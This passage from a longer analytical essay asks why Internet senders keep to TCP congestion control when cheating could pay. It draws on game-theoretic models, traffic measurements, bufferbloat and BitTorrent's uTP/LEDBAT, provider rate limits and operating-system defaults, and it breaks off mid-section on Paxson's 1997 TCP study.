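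The nearest thing to retaliation on record is operators copying a more aggressive algorithm. Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, argue that CUBIC displaced NewReno partly because it was more aggressive and took bandwidth from NewReno connections, so operators who cared about speed had little choice but to switch too. Those operators were catching up with a faster rival, and CUBIC, like NewReno, slows down after losses.

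Avramopoulos notes that universal cheating is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. He thinks the players settled on TCP as the obvious choice because it had worked for decades, it treated competitors evenly, and they could see that the alternative led to collapse. This makes sense if the players were weighing the alternatives, but he infers that they think ahead from TCP's survival, and TCP would also have survived if most of them had never made a choice.

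### What if nobody slowed down?

The threat of retaliation in the repeated game is only as strong as the damage that universal cheating would do. In the repeated-game example, universal cheating loses 70 of the link's 100 units. In the earlier example of ten senders, each received as much when all ten cheated as when everyone was polite. Retaliation there would take away the cheat's advantage but leave it no worse off than before it cheated, so restraint would not be worthwhile however patient the sender was.

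In *Is the "Law of the Jungle" Sustainable for the Internet?* (2009), Bonald, Feuillet and Proutière studied a network in which every source transmits at its maximum rate and makes up for losses with ideal coding, which lets the receiver rebuild a file from any large enough set of packets. They found that such a network generally does not collapse. For most layouts, its efficiency, measured by the load it could sustain, stayed above 90% as long as each source's maximum rate was ten to a hundred times smaller than link capacity.

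With ideal coding, no arriving packet is a duplicate, so everything that gets through a single link is useful, however many packets the queue drops. Capacity is wasted only when a packet crosses one link and a later link drops it. In the 1986 collapse, by contrast, senders were filling the network with repeats of data that had often already arrived.

If the result carries over to real networks, it helps explain why the Internet might survive a good deal of cheating, but it weakens the case that fear of collapse prevents cheating. If universal cheating left the two connections in Avramopoulos's example with 90% of the link, or 45 units each instead of 15, the patience threshold would rise from 0.53 to (90 − 50)/(90 − 45), about 0.89. Players would have to be more patient to keep cooperating because universal cheating would do them less harm.

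### Choosing between BBR and CUBIC

Mishra and colleagues study a choice that companies have made in practice. In their game, each player is a website that chooses either CUBIC or BBR to maximize its throughput. They ask whether BBR's advantage would eventually lead every website to adopt it.

A few BBR connections among many CUBIC ones take more than a fair share of the link. If every connection runs BBR, each gets exactly a fair share, because there are no CUBIC connections left to take bandwidth from. Somewhere between these points, BBR's average may fall to the fair share. That mixture would be a Nash equilibrium, because one more site moving to BBR would push BBR's average below CUBIC's, and one moving back to CUBIC would do worse than if it had stayed. If BBR's average stays above the fair share in every mixture, all sites end up on BBR.

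In most of the conditions the researchers tested, BBR's advantage shrank enough to produce a stable mixture of BBR and CUBIC connections. As more connections run BBR, the queue space they occupy together grows more slowly than their number, so each gets less. The researchers ran 50 connections over links of 50 and 100 Mbit/s, trying every split between the two algorithms ten times. The stable mixtures were close to what their model predicted, except with very long queues. Longer queues favoured CUBIC, which fills whatever space there is. In a separate test with three different round-trip times, the connections using CUBIC at equilibrium were those with the shortest round-trip times.

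BBRv2, a gentler version of BBR, also settled into mixtures with CUBIC, usually with a larger share of CUBIC than mixtures with the original BBR had. Copa, an algorithm that Meta reportedly uses for uploads, got less throughput than CUBIC in every mixture, so a site interested only in speed would have no reason to adopt it. Sites also had little reason to switch in either direction to reduce delay, because all connections at a bottleneck wait in the same queue.

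The 2023 surveys found both algorithms in wide use, as the model predicts, but this is weak support because companies with different needs might have chosen different algorithms anyway. The experiments used long transfers, while much real traffic comes in short bursts. A company also tends to choose an algorithm for connections that cross many bottlenecks, each with its own balance point. The model does explain how the switch to a more aggressive algorithm can stop partway without anyone enforcing a limit. It does not explain why companies stay within this pair of algorithms, because none of its players can switch off congestion control.

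## How much does a sender gain by refusing to slow down?

Most of the game-theoretic models assume that several long transfers compete for one full link, where the most aggressive transfer takes the largest share. Felten's readers told him in 2003 that cheating gains less than he supposed. If real transfers rarely compete under these conditions, his readers were right, and most senders would have little reason to cheat.

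### When two transfers compete

Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) argue in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* that competition between congestion control algorithms (CCAs) no longer determines how much bandwidth most flows get. Two flows compete only if they share a bottleneck and their packets wait in the same queue there. Suppose two people in different cities download from the same server, and each download is limited by that person's home connection. Neither can take bandwidth from the other, even though they share the server's link. Two neighbours may share a bottleneck and still not compete if their provider keeps a separate queue for each customer.

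A link can also be congested without this kind of competition. Thousands of short web transfers can overload the link between two networks, delaying or dropping packets, but no single transfer lasts long enough for its algorithm to affect its share. The paper puts the 2014 dispute between Netflix and the Internet provider Comcast in this class. The link between the two companies was too small for the total demand, and a larger one solved the problem. This classification is debatable, because once a full link holds a video below its intended rate, the sender's algorithm affects its share again for as long as data is waiting to be sent.

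The three conditions seldom occur together because of the size of transfers, the kind of data and the shape of the network.

Most TCP transfers are small. Ahmad and Wu, in *Measuring characteristics of TCP connections at Internet scale*, sampled 1% of the TCP connections that reached Cloudflare's servers between 7 and 15 October 2025. The server sent 12 packets or fewer in half of them, and 107 or fewer in 90%. The median amount of data was 6 kB over HTTP/2, the newer of the web protocols in the sample, and 4.8 kB over the older ones. A modern sender usually opens with a window of 10 packets, about 14.6 kB, so the median connection's data fits into the first window and the congestion control algorithm never has to slow down. The sample covers only connections that closed normally, and it includes little traffic from the big video services because Cloudflare mostly serves other companies'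 websites.

Most traffic is video, and a video needs only so many bits per second. Even live game streaming uses at most 20 to 30 Mbit/s, according to Brown and colleagues, so three such streams fit on a 100 Mbit/s line. On a slower line, the player switches to a lower picture quality and requests less data. Sending video faster than the viewer watches it can cause packet losses. *Trickle*, by Ghobadi, Cheng and colleagues, describes how YouTube's bursts of data caused such losses, and how its servers could avoid them by capping the congestion window according to the video's streaming rate and the round-trip time.

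Most paths are also short. Large companies keep servers inside Internet providers' networks or connect to those networks directly, and Google has direct connections to networks that hold more than 60% of end users' address blocks. Providers also tend to enlarge the links between networks before they fill. The likely bottleneck is therefore the access link between a customer and the provider, where the competing traffic mostly belongs to one household. That household's transfers compete only when their combined demand exceeds the link's capacity.

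The last part of this argument has exceptions. *Persistent Last-mile Congestion* reports no consistent congestion near the customer in 90% of the networks monitored. But the congestion was usually in large consumer networks, so the other 10% may serve far more than a tenth of users. The number of networks with such congestion rose by 55% during the COVID-19 outbreak. In Japan, the researchers traced the problem to old equipment shared by many subscribers, and at peak hours some providers' wired connections were slower than mobile ones.

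### What limits real transfers

To test their hypothesis, Brown and colleagues analysed M-Lab speed tests from June 2023. They looked for transfers whose speed jumped to a new level partway through, which could mean that a competing transfer had started or stopped. Of the flows in the data, 5,761 had too few measurements to analyse. Of the 4,133 left, 4,008 were application-limited or receiver-limited, meaning that the sending program had too little to send or that the receiving computer would accept only so much data at a time. Another 90 looked like mobile connections, where the network keeps customers' traffic apart. Only 35 remained, and most of those changed speed few times if at all. (The paper prints the total as both 9,984 and 9,894, but only the second fits the arithmetic.)

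The count of 35 may be too low. The researchers excluded any flow that was application- or receiver-limited at any point. Speed tests are meant to fill the path, so it is odd that 97% of them counted as limited at one end or the other, and some may have been limited by the network most of the time. The researchers treated a connection as mobile if its longest and shortest round trips differed by at least 100 milliseconds, a rule that would also catch a home line whose queue a competing download had filled. This second problem is minor, because restoring all 90 flows excluded as mobile would raise the count only to 125, or 3%.

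The paper itself raises a caveat that matters more here, which is that passive data cannot settle whether flows compete. The tests ran CUBIC or BBR, so they don't show what a more aggressive sender would have got. The paper proposes an active test instead, in which a probe varies its own rate and measures whether the other traffic on the path speeds up and slows down in response. On an emulated 48 Mbit/s link, the probe gave clearly higher readings against long Reno and BBR downloads than against video, short transfers or traffic sent at a constant rate. No one appears to have since surveyed the real Internet with this method.

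Older traffic studies found a similar but weaker pattern than the M-Lab analysis. Brown and colleagues cite work by João Taveira Araújo and others in which less than 40% of traffic was free of limits set by the application, the sending computer or the receiver. *On rate limitation mechanisms for TCP throughput*, a longer version of that work by Landa, Araujo and colleagues, used five years of recordings from a single link and concluded that something other than network capacity held back more than half of the incoming traffic in the largest flows.

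In *TCP ex Machina*, a mailing-list message, co-author Clegg (2013) describes limits on sending speed other than congestion control. Sites such as YouTube paced their own transfers, operating systems capped the window, and devices along the path throttled traffic. He thought the share of traffic under such limits was growing. In a separate analysis of several billion packets, he found little correlation between how many packets a flow lost and how fast it ran, whereas he would have expected a stronger one if congestion control were setting most speeds.

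These recordings came from Japan and are more than a decade old. Taken at face value, they still leave up to two fifths of the traffic on that link with no cap at either end, and an aggressive sender could have gained there if the other conditions held. Newer evidence on the limits comes from mobile networks. *R-TCP* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes operators that throttle customers who have used up their data allowance, and reports flows under such limits on a country-scale service. The operator sets the speed of those flows, so a sender that pushed harder would mostly lose more packets.

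### What a cheat saves on a web page

A short transfer can still gain by starting faster. A 60 kB web page needs 42 packets. A server that starts with a window of 10 packets and doubles it each round trip sends 10, then 20, then the last 12, and finishes in three round trips. A server that cheated by starting with 30 packets would send 30 and then 12, and finish in two, saving 50 milliseconds on a path with a 50-millisecond round trip. Opening an encrypted connection usually takes two round trips first, so the visitor would wait four round trips instead of five.

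The table shows the same comparison for other sizes, assuming no packets are lost. The first row is the median size of Cloudflare's HTTP/2 connections, and the third is the size that only 10% of them exceed.

| Data sent | Packets | Round trips, first window of 10 | Round trips, first window of 30 | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kB | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 kB | 42 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 146 kB | 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
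| 1 MB | 685 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The saving never exceeds two round trips, because a sender that starts with a third of the window catches up after doubling it twice. Nobody would notice that difference on a download that lasts minutes.

For a company that serves web pages, a round trip may be worth having all the same. Ahmad and Wu report that the size of the first window changed performance by as much as 30 to 40% for smaller connections in Cloudflare's own experiments. Felten was therefore right to insist in 2003 that skipping slow start still offered something. The risk is that a burst of 30 packets overflows a queue and the resending costs more time than the burst saved. But the median path in Cloudflare's data could hold about 50 packets in transit, so on many paths the burst would fit. (Some of those paths run between data centres, which have faster links than most homes.)

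### Where cheating pays well

The argument from short transfers is based on the number of connections, but a few large connections carry a disproportionate share of the bytes. In Cloudflare's sample, the median HTTP/2 connection carried 6 kB, while the mean was 390 kB. The large connections last long enough to compete for bandwidth.

Brown and colleagues accept that software updates and other long downloads can compete on an access link, and tests show how much an aggressive algorithm gains there. Philip et al. (2021) cite earlier findings that on home links CUBIC takes up to 80% of the bandwidth against NewReno, 1.6 times an equal share. The gain grows with the number of competitors. *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet* (Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020) cites several research groups that saw a single BBR flow hold 35 to 40% of a link against as many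 as 16 CUBIC flows, where an equal share would have been about 6%. On a 100 Mbit/s link, a 10 GB download would take nearly four hours at that equal share and under 40 minutes at 35%. Few homes run 17 long downloads at once, so 1.6 times is nearer to what a household would see. A sender that never slowed down at all could take more.

Opening parallel connections has a similar effect without any change to the algorithm. In the game described in the last section, Zhang and colleagues give each user a share of the link in proportion to n/R, where n is the number of connections and R is the round-trip time. If round-trip times are equal and the only competitor has a single connection, a user gets 50% of the link with one connection, 67% with two, 75% with three and 86% with six. With so little competition, most of the gain comes from the first few extra connections, which may be one reason video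 players stop at five or six.

Because of the R in the formula, even senders that slow down when they should don't divide a link equally. If one user's server is 20 milliseconds away and another's is 100, the first user gets 83% of the link when each has one connection, and the second would need five connections to get an equal share. It isn't obvious whether opening those five connections would count as cheating.

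Parallel connections also get around slow start. Six connections that each start with a window of 10 packets can send 60 packets in the first round trip, so a 60 kB page split evenly among them would arrive in one round trip instead of three.

The largest gains are on paths that lose packets for reasons other than congestion, such as interference on a wireless link. Standard TCP slows down after any loss. Zhang and colleagues use a well-known approximation of its speed in packets per second,

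1 / (R√(2p/3) + 4R × 1.84 × (p^1.5 + 32p^3.5)),

where p is the fraction of packets lost and the receiver acknowledges every packet. The first term reflects the halving of the window, and the second the time that the sender spends stopped, waiting for a timer to expire. With a round trip of a tenth of a second and 1% loss, the formula gives about 112 packets a second, or 1.3 Mbit/s, however fast the link is. On an otherwise empty 100 Mbit/s link, a sender that ignored those losses would deliver about 99 Mbit/s, more than 70 times as much. Even at a loss rate of 0.01%, standard TCP reaches only about 15 Mbit/s.

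A sender on such a path gains without having any competitor, so the three conditions don't apply to that gain. It also harms no one while the link has spare capacity. But a sender that ignores random loss and can't tell it from congestion will also ignore congestion. Brown, Ananthanarayanan and their colleagues cite a proof that, in a simple model, no algorithm that responds to loss can be TCP-friendly and also stay efficient under a given level of random loss.

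This fits the pattern of which kinds of restraint have eroded. Companies gave up TCP-friendliness on long, fast paths, where it slowed their traffic most because every loss greatly reduces throughput. They kept slowing down when capacity falls, which barely affects the throughput of a lone sender on a path because it cannot send faster than the link anyway. This evidence is only suggestive, since the companies might have made the same choices for other reasons, such as keeping queues short.

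### Were the gains already small in the 1990s?

A fast start saves very little time on a slow link. At 56 kbit/s, the speed of a late-1990s modem, the 60 kB page takes about nine seconds to download. Starting from a window of one packet leaves the line idle for a single round trip, perhaps a tenth of a second, before the window is large enough to keep it busy. The modem was also usually the bottleneck, and it carried only its owner's transfers, so a home user who cheated could gain little except by slowing their own other downloads.

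People in universities and offices, by contrast, had fast local networks and often shared one slow line to the outside, the arrangement in which Jacobson watched connections fail. Suppose 30 people each fetch a 60 kB page over a shared 1.5 Mbit/s line. Each gets 50 kbit/s and waits about ten seconds. If one sender puts ten times as many packets into the queue as each of the others, it gets 10/39 of the line, or 385 kbit/s, and finishes in about 1.25 seconds. All three conditions hold for everyone on the line, and for ordinary web pages as well as long downloads.

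Measurements from the 1990s of how common this was are hard to find, and the closest are slightly later. Zhang, Breslau and colleagues (2002), in *On the Characteristics and Origins of Internet Flow Rates*, wrote a program that infers from recorded packets what limited each flow, and ran it on eight recordings made between January 2001 and January 2002. Congestion limited 22% to 43% of the bytes and was the first or second most common limit in every recording. Caps on the window at the sender or receiver limited 8% to 48%. Counted by flow, however, congestion was the main limit for no more than 4%, while more than 90% were limited by their short length or by waiting for their application.

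By 2001, most connections had little to gain from refusing to slow down, but those carrying a quarter to two fifths of the traffic had a good deal to gain. Congestion probably limited a larger share of the traffic in the decade before, when paths were slower. A cap on the window limits a connection only when the path can hold more data than the cap allows, and slower paths hold less.

The later change may also be smaller than the 2023 paper implies. Araújo found that less than 40% of traffic was free of limits at either end, which is not far from the range for congestion in 2001, although the two studies define their categories differently and looked at different links. Not every user got a fast line, either. Measurement Lab's *Underload* shows transfer speeds in more than 90 countries from 2012 to 2018, with the upper end rising faster than the lower. Brown and colleagues say that the slowest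 links, where a path holds less than one packet per connection, remain an open question, because earlier work found that congestion control can divide them very unequally for about 20 seconds.

Small gains can therefore explain restraint among most home users in any period and on most web connections now. They do not explain why most people on shared lines in the late 1980s and 1990s held back when they could have made their downloads several times faster.

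## Who suffers when a sender refuses to slow down?

More senders would forgo the small gains from cheating if cheating also harmed them. According to the self-harm explanation, it does, because an aggressive sender often fills the same queue that its owner's other traffic waits in.

### The queue in the home modem

A household's uplink, the half of its access link that carries data out to the Internet, might run at 10 Mbit/s. The network inside the house is much faster, so when a computer there uploads a large file, packets reach the modem faster than it can send them on, and they queue in its memory. A queue of 1 MB (8 megabits) takes 0.8 seconds to clear. Because the queue is first-in-first-out, the household's other outgoing packets also wait 0.8 seconds, including those for voice calls, games and web page requests. Downloads slow down too, because their acknowledgments leave through the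 same queue. With a 64 kB window, the largest that TCP's original format allows, a download runs at about 10 Mbit/s when the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, but at about 0.6 Mbit/s when the queue lengthens the round trip to 0.85 seconds.

Engineers call this problem bufferbloat. The buffer, meaning the memory that holds the queue, is so large for the speed of its link that a full one causes long delays. Peterson and Cooper (2009), in *Report from the IETF Workshop on Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Infrastructure, May 28, 2008*, record delays of one to four seconds in cable modems from several manufacturers, whose common standard did not specify a buffer size. One of their examples is a buffer of 32 to 64 kB on an uplink of 250 to 500 kbit/s, which works out at between half a second and two seconds. (They print the buffer sizes in Kbps, evidently a slip.)

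Standard TCP also causes this delay, because it fills the buffer before it backs off. Suppose the household's round trip takes 40 milliseconds when the queue is empty. The path holds 50 kB in transit and another 1 MB in the buffer, so the upload loses a packet when its window reaches about 1,050 kB. TCP then halves the window to 525 kB, but 475 kB of that is still in the queue. The queuing delay drops from 0.8 seconds to 0.38 and then climbs again.

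A sender that never slowed down would keep the delay at 0.8 seconds and add heavy losses. If it pushed 20 Mbit/s into the modem, the modem would drop about half of all packets, including half of any phone call. The upload would go no faster than a compliant one, so on a line like this, refusing to slow down would badly disrupt the owner's other traffic for no gain. Following the standard rules is better, but calls and games still suffer.

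### How BitTorrent came to yield

BitTorrent users suffered from their own uploads. In this file-sharing protocol, each user's computer uploads pieces of a file to others while it downloads the rest. Shalunov (2008), in *Users want P2P, we make it work*, described the problem to the IETF workshop on behalf of BitTorrent, Inc., which made the popular BitTorrent program μTorrent. A typical program opened several TCP connections for uploading, and together they filled the modem's buffer, even though each could be running standard TCP. This usually added one to four seconds of delay, which starved the user's other connections and made calls and games impossible.

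Users could limit the program by hand, but the manual of libtorrent, a separate implementation of the protocol, explains why capping uploads at 80% of the uplink worked badly. Many providers did not advertise the uplink's speed, so users had trouble working out the cap. The remaining 20% went unused when nobody was using the connection for anything else, and it was often too little for good browsing when somebody was.

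BitTorrent's engineers instead wrote a new transport protocol, uTP, that slows down when delay rises rather than waiting for packet loss. Shalunov reported a test of the same kind of congestion control in another BitTorrent product, BitTorrent DNA, in which one computer played an online game while uploading game updates. When the upload used TCP, the game's round-trip times rose to 2,000 milliseconds or more and stayed there. With the new method, they were 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the upload ran at essentially the same speed. The company ran the test itself, but the result matches what queueing theory predicts, since an upload needs only a short queue to keep a link busy.

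The workshop led the IETF to take up the method, and Shalunov, Hazel and colleagues (2012), in *Low Extra Delay Background Transport (LEDBAT)*, published it as RFC 6817, an experimental specification. It works as follows. The sender stamps each packet with the time. The receiver subtracts the stamp from the time on its own clock and returns the difference. The two clocks may disagree, but the same error enters every measurement and cancels out when the sender compares one with another. The sender treats the lowest delay of roughly the last ten minutes as the delay of an empty path, and anything above it as time spent in a queue. Once per round trip, in effect, it changes its window by

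G × (T − q) / T packets,

where q is the measured queueing delay, T is a target of at most 100 milliseconds, and G is a constant of at most 1.

With G at 1 and T at 100 milliseconds, the window grows by one packet per round trip when the queue is empty, which is Jacobson's rate. It grows by half a packet when the queue adds 50 milliseconds of delay and stays the same when the queue adds 100. If someone in the house starts an ordinary TCP upload and the queue grows to 0.8 seconds, the window shrinks by seven packets per round trip until it reaches a minimum of about two. After a loss the sender halves its window, as standard TCP does, so even if the delay measurements are wrong, LEDBAT is no more aggressive than standard TCP.

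Shalunov and colleagues chose the 100-millisecond target to stay well below 150 milliseconds, the one-way delay that an international guideline treats as acceptable for most voice calls. On the 10 Mbit/s uplink, a delay of 100 milliseconds means a queue of 125 kB, an eighth of the size in the earlier example.

LEDBAT senders do not always share a link fairly. If one is already holding the queue at 100 milliseconds, a newcomer may measure that delay as the baseline for an empty path and add another 100 milliseconds. The first sender then backs off, sometimes until the newcomer has the whole link. Shalunov and colleagues expected small gaps in real traffic to prevent this in most cases, and they cared less about fairness between background transfers than about using the link fully.

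### Self-interest or pressure?

Shalunov's 2008 paper listed the delays and Internet providers' slowing or blocking of BitTorrent as the two main problems for users. So from early on the company had both its users' delays and the providers' interference as reasons to act, and its later statements emphasize each in turn. BitTorrent's *Changing the game with μTP* (2009) presents the protocol as a way to remove the problem that providers used to justify interference. Five weeks later, BitTorrent's *Testing µTP* (2009) denied that the company had designed uTP for the providers and said it had built the protocol from the start to help consumers. The two accounts are compatible because users gain from both faster browsing and an end to throttling.

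BitTorrent was under outside pressure. According to TorrentFreak's *uTorrent 2.0 To Eliminate The Need For ISP Throttling*, internet providers had been slowing its traffic for years, and Comcast, a large American cable provider, had started preventing customers from uploading files they had finished downloading. In early 2007 BitTorrent's inventor, Bram Cohen, was still telling providers to invest in better networks. In March 2008 BitTorrent and Comcast announced an agreement under which Comcast would stop singling out particular protocols by the end of the year, and BitTorrent would adapt its programs to a new network design and publish the changes.

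The agreement is unlikely to have caused the change. Two months later, Shalunov reported that about 7 million people had already used the new congestion control, which must have taken longer than two months to write and distribute. The throttling is harder to rule out as a cause because it started earlier.

A less flattering theory was that uTP was a way to hide traffic from internet providers. The Register's *Bittorrent declares war on VoIP, gamers* (2008) presented it as a reaction to Bell Canada's traffic management. Four days later, the same writer's *BitTorrent net meltdown delayed* (2008), also in The Register, withdrew part of the charge. It accepted that uTP was meant to detect and avoid congestion, but reported that users on message boards were celebrating because uTP got them past their provider's controls. BitTorrent conceded that uTP was practically invisible to some of the providers'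 equipment, but called this a side effect that it did not expect to last.

Evasion could also have made uTP look faster in early speed tests. BitTorrent cited preliminary results from University of Washington researchers in which uTP was as fast as TCP at its best and possibly faster. One explanation it offered was that providers had been discriminating against BitTorrent traffic sent over TCP. Users who switched might therefore have gained speed because their provider no longer recognised the traffic, whether or not uTP's restraint had any effect.

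The design of uTP is better evidence of motive than the statements. Escaping throttling did not require uTP to give way to other traffic, yet the company put engineering work into making it do so. BitTorrent's *Visualizing µTP* (2009) describes a routine test in which each new version uploaded over an office DSL line while staff measured the delay to calls, games and browsing on the same line. A company would run this test if it worried about its users' own connections. Self-interest explains the form of the restraint well, and the throttling probably made the restraint more urgent.

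Self-inflicted harm took years to have this effect, though. Customers had been complaining about delayed calls and games since 2005, according to Peterson and Cooper, but uTP became the default for μTorrent only with version 2.0, still in testing in late 2009. Users who suffered the delays did not necessarily know what caused them, and those who did could only adjust their upload caps. The change reached most of them because one company's programs served about two thirds of BitTorrent users. Many developers outside the company were sceptical even after they could read the code, according to TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Open Sources ‘Improved’ BitTorrent Protocol*.

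The restraint also applied only to traffic whose owner could wait. apenwarr (2012), in *When there's only one*, was happy for BitTorrent to give way to a neighbour's email, hoping the neighbour's software would do the same. Using uTP for email and browsing too would give them the same priority as BitTorrent and defeat the purpose. A household gains when its background transfers yield to its own calls, but it has no such reason to let its calls yield to somebody else's download.

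### When the harm falls on someone else

Even with BitTorrent, some of the harm fell on neighbours who got nothing from the file-sharing. On a cable network, hundreds or thousands of customers can share the equipment at the provider's end, and each modem has to request a turn before it sends. Peterson and Cooper explain that a modem that is already sending can attach its next request to the data. A modem that uploads constantly therefore keeps getting ahead of a neighbour's phone call, which sends a packet only every 20 or 30 milliseconds and has to compete for a new turn.

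The self-harm explanation fits servers much less well, and servers send most of the Internet's data. A company that overfills the queue in front of a customer's downlink doesn't share that link. If the queue holds 1 MB and the link runs at 10 Mbit/s, a full queue delays the whole household's incoming traffic by 0.8 seconds, while the company's transfers to everyone else run as before. The company suffers only if the customer blames it for the delay, and in the BitTorrent years customers called their Internet providers' service desks.

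Some of the harm falls directly on the company, because its own packets wait in that queue and get lost there. This gave YouTube a reason to smooth out its bursts of video. But a delay of 0.8 seconds doesn't hurt a software download, so its sender can keep filling the queue without making its own service worse.

Companies manage traffic differently on links where they alone would suffer from congestion. Brown and colleagues describe how Google runs the private network that connects its data centres. Applications report how much bandwidth they need, and a central system decides what each one gets. Google does not rely on its applications to restrain themselves, even though it owns them all.

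### How much enforcement is there?

Congestion control persisted without enforcement, but providers routinely limit how much bandwidth each customer can take. Brown and colleagues write that providers typically hold each access line to the rate in its contract, whether or not the network is congested. The reason is partly commercial. American providers sell between 3 and 11 plans each, at $20 to $120 a month, and a customer who notices the limit may pay for a faster plan.

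A provider can enforce a rate limit by shaping, which queues the excess packets, or by policing, which drops them. A 2016 study by Flach and colleagues found policing on 7% of the paths it measured. That figure understates how common limits are because it leaves out shaping, which is hard to detect from outside. Under either method, a sender gains nothing by exceeding the limit, as with the throttled mobile flows described earlier.

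Satellite networks, like mobile ones, keep each customer's traffic separate from other customers' traffic. Providers also slow particular applications. Brown and colleagues cite a study that found 77 pairs of a provider and an application it throttled.

Comcast's replacement for blocking BitTorrent also enforced bandwidth sharing between customers. According to CITP Blog's *Comcast and BitTorrent*, the company would slow its highest-volume users during congestion, whatever they were doing. In the trials that Peterson and Cooper report, all traffic started with priority. When a shared link was nearly full, customers who had been using a lot of bandwidth for some minutes temporarily lost that priority. The system could not tell the members of a household apart, so one person's file-sharing could slow another's browsing.

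Per-subscriber isolation caps or separates each customer's traffic, mostly at the edge of the network. It resembles the separate queues that Nagle wanted in 1985, but it applies to whole customers and does not check whether a sender halves its window after a loss. In a household, office or university that shares one line, an aggressive download can still squeeze out one that slows down. Isolation between customers therefore can't explain why colleagues on shared lines in the 1990s held back from one another.

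*The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*, by McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren, reports that many networks have deployed fair queuing, which gives competing flows equal shares of a full link. The paper counts all traffic between two computers as one flow, so opening extra connections would gain a sender nothing, and a sender that exceeded its share would lose the excess. If such routers were everywhere, a sender that refused to slow down could not take capacity from others. But the paper assumes that this enforcement will become pervasive, which implies that it had not yet, and Brown and colleagues still described a network that plays a passive role on congested links in 2024.

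McCullough and colleagues also show why senders still need to show restraint when each customer's rate is limited. Suppose two servers share a 20 Mbit/s link in the middle of the network. One is sending to a customer whose access link carries 20 Mbit/s, the other to a customer whose access link carries only 2. If both send at 20 and the router splits the shared link equally, each gets 10 through it. The slow customer can receive only 2 of those 10, so the other 8 cross the shared link and are then wasted. The fast customer gets 10 Mbit/s but could have had 18 if the other server had slowed down. In their simulations, simple adjustments that each sender would make for its own benefit greatly reduced this waste, but senders still had to change their behaviour even with a router enforcing equal shares.

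The IETF's recent design for keeping delays short, L4S, does not depend on policing either. It separates traffic that keeps queues short from traffic that fills buffers. *Low Latency, Low Loss, and Scalable Throughput (L4S) Internet Service* (RFC 9330) contrasts L4S with older schemes that speed up some packets at the expense of others. Those schemes need policing or contracts to stop everyone from claiming the faster treatment. L4S still works when all traffic uses it, so RFC 9330 calls it "a service that gives without taking" and concludes that it needs neither policing nor contracts.

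One flow can have a short queue without lengthening another's, but on a full link its extra bandwidth has to come from the other flows. Brown and colleagues object that L4S prescribes how senders in its low-delay class should behave but does not make a flow's bandwidth independent of its congestion control algorithm. Each flow's share still depends on whether the other senders follow the prescription.

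## Did a few operating-system vendors decide for everyone?

Most people whose computers send data more slowly when the network is congested never chose that behaviour, which came with their operating system. If this explains the restraint, the choices that mattered were made by the few companies and projects that write operating systems. A vendor also weighs the choice differently from a single sender, because its customers share the network with one another.

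### Who can change the algorithm

TCP runs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. To send data, a program opens a connection and hands the data to the kernel. The kernel cuts the data into packets, decides when each packet leaves, and maintains the congestion window, which the program cannot edit.

Linux gives programs a little more choice. According to Linux man-pages' *tcp(7)*, whoever configures the kernel sets the default algorithm, and an administrator can change it for the whole machine. Since Linux 2.6.13, a program can also request an algorithm for one of its own connections, but an ordinary program can request only Reno or the machine's default unless the administrator has allowed others. A program with network-administration rights can pick any algorithm the kernel has loaded. Loading another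 one requires the same rights, as the kernel code in OpenBMC's *tcp_cong.c* shows.

These rules restrain programs, but the owner of a computer can usually act as its administrator and, on Linux, change the default algorithm with one command. The algorithms that come with the system all slow down in some way when the network is congested, so an owner who wanted to ignore congestion would have to write the code or find someone who had. Christin and colleagues count that work as a deterrent to switching, but universities and computer companies in the 1990s employed people who could have done it. The kernel's privileges explain why a browser or a game could not cheat over TCP without its user's knowledge, but not why skilled owners left the algorithm alone.

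### What the main systems shipped

Berkeley's version of Unix, known as BSD, supplied the first defaults for congestion control, Tahoe in 1988 and Reno in 1990. Several workstation makers built their systems from Berkeley's code and got its congestion control too. SunOS 4.1, for example, inherited Tahoe. Apple's current systems also took their networking code from BSD. Microsoft wrote its own TCP, which Windows 95 and Windows NT shared, and the Linux developers wrote theirs.

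By September 2006 Linux had replaced Reno with BIC as its default. BIC behaves like Reno while the window is below 14 packets and grows faster above that. By the end of 2007 the Linux default was CUBIC. Windows and Apple's systems now default to CUBIC too, while FreeBSD, a descendant of Berkeley's system, kept NewReno until 2023. Each change altered how a great many machines compete for bandwidth, and most of their owners took no part in it. Defaults help explain both why Jacobson's algorithm lasted so long and why most servers no longer run it.

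### Why a large vendor might prefer restraint

One theory that Felten considered in his post for CITP was that Microsoft had an interest in a network that worked. The queue formula from the ten-sender example shows how much this depends on market share. Suppose that senders exactly fill a link, and that one vendor's machines then start sending five times as fast while the others carry on as before. If the vendor supplies a fraction s of the senders, total demand rises to

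D = 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s

times the link's capacity. Each of the vendor's machines gets 5/D times its old speed, everyone else gets 1/D, and the queue drops a fraction 1 − 1/D of all packets.

| Vendor's share of senders | Speed of its customers | Speed of everyone else | Packets dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 times | 0.96 times | 4% |
| 10% | 3.6 times | 0.71 times | 29% |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 0.33 times | 67% |
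| 90% | 1.09 times | 0.22 times | 78% |
| 100% | no change | – | 80% |

If a vendor with 90% of the senders shipped an aggressive default, its customers would gain only 9% more speed, and nearly four in five of their packets would be lost. Even if every other sender stopped sending, the gain could not exceed 11%, because the vendor's customers already have nine tenths of the link. Such a vendor has a good selfish reason to ship a restrained default, even without the threat of retaliation.

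A vendor with 1% of the senders is in almost the same position as a lone cheat. If it cheated, its customers' connections would run nearly five times faster, and the customers would hardly notice the losses. The gain would be even larger if other senders slowed down in response, as TCP senders do. Market share can therefore explain Microsoft's restraint, but it also implies that the makers of minor systems, such as Linux in the 1990s, should have cheated.

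### What happened when programmers started from scratch

Linux overloaded the network in its early years, apparently by mistake. In 1997 Vern Paxson, a networking researcher, published an analysis of recordings of about 20,000 TCP connections. His program contained a model of each operating system's rules. Whenever an acknowledgment reached the sender, the program worked out which packets the sender was now allowed to transmit. If the sender transmitted any others, either it had exceeded its window or the model was wrong.

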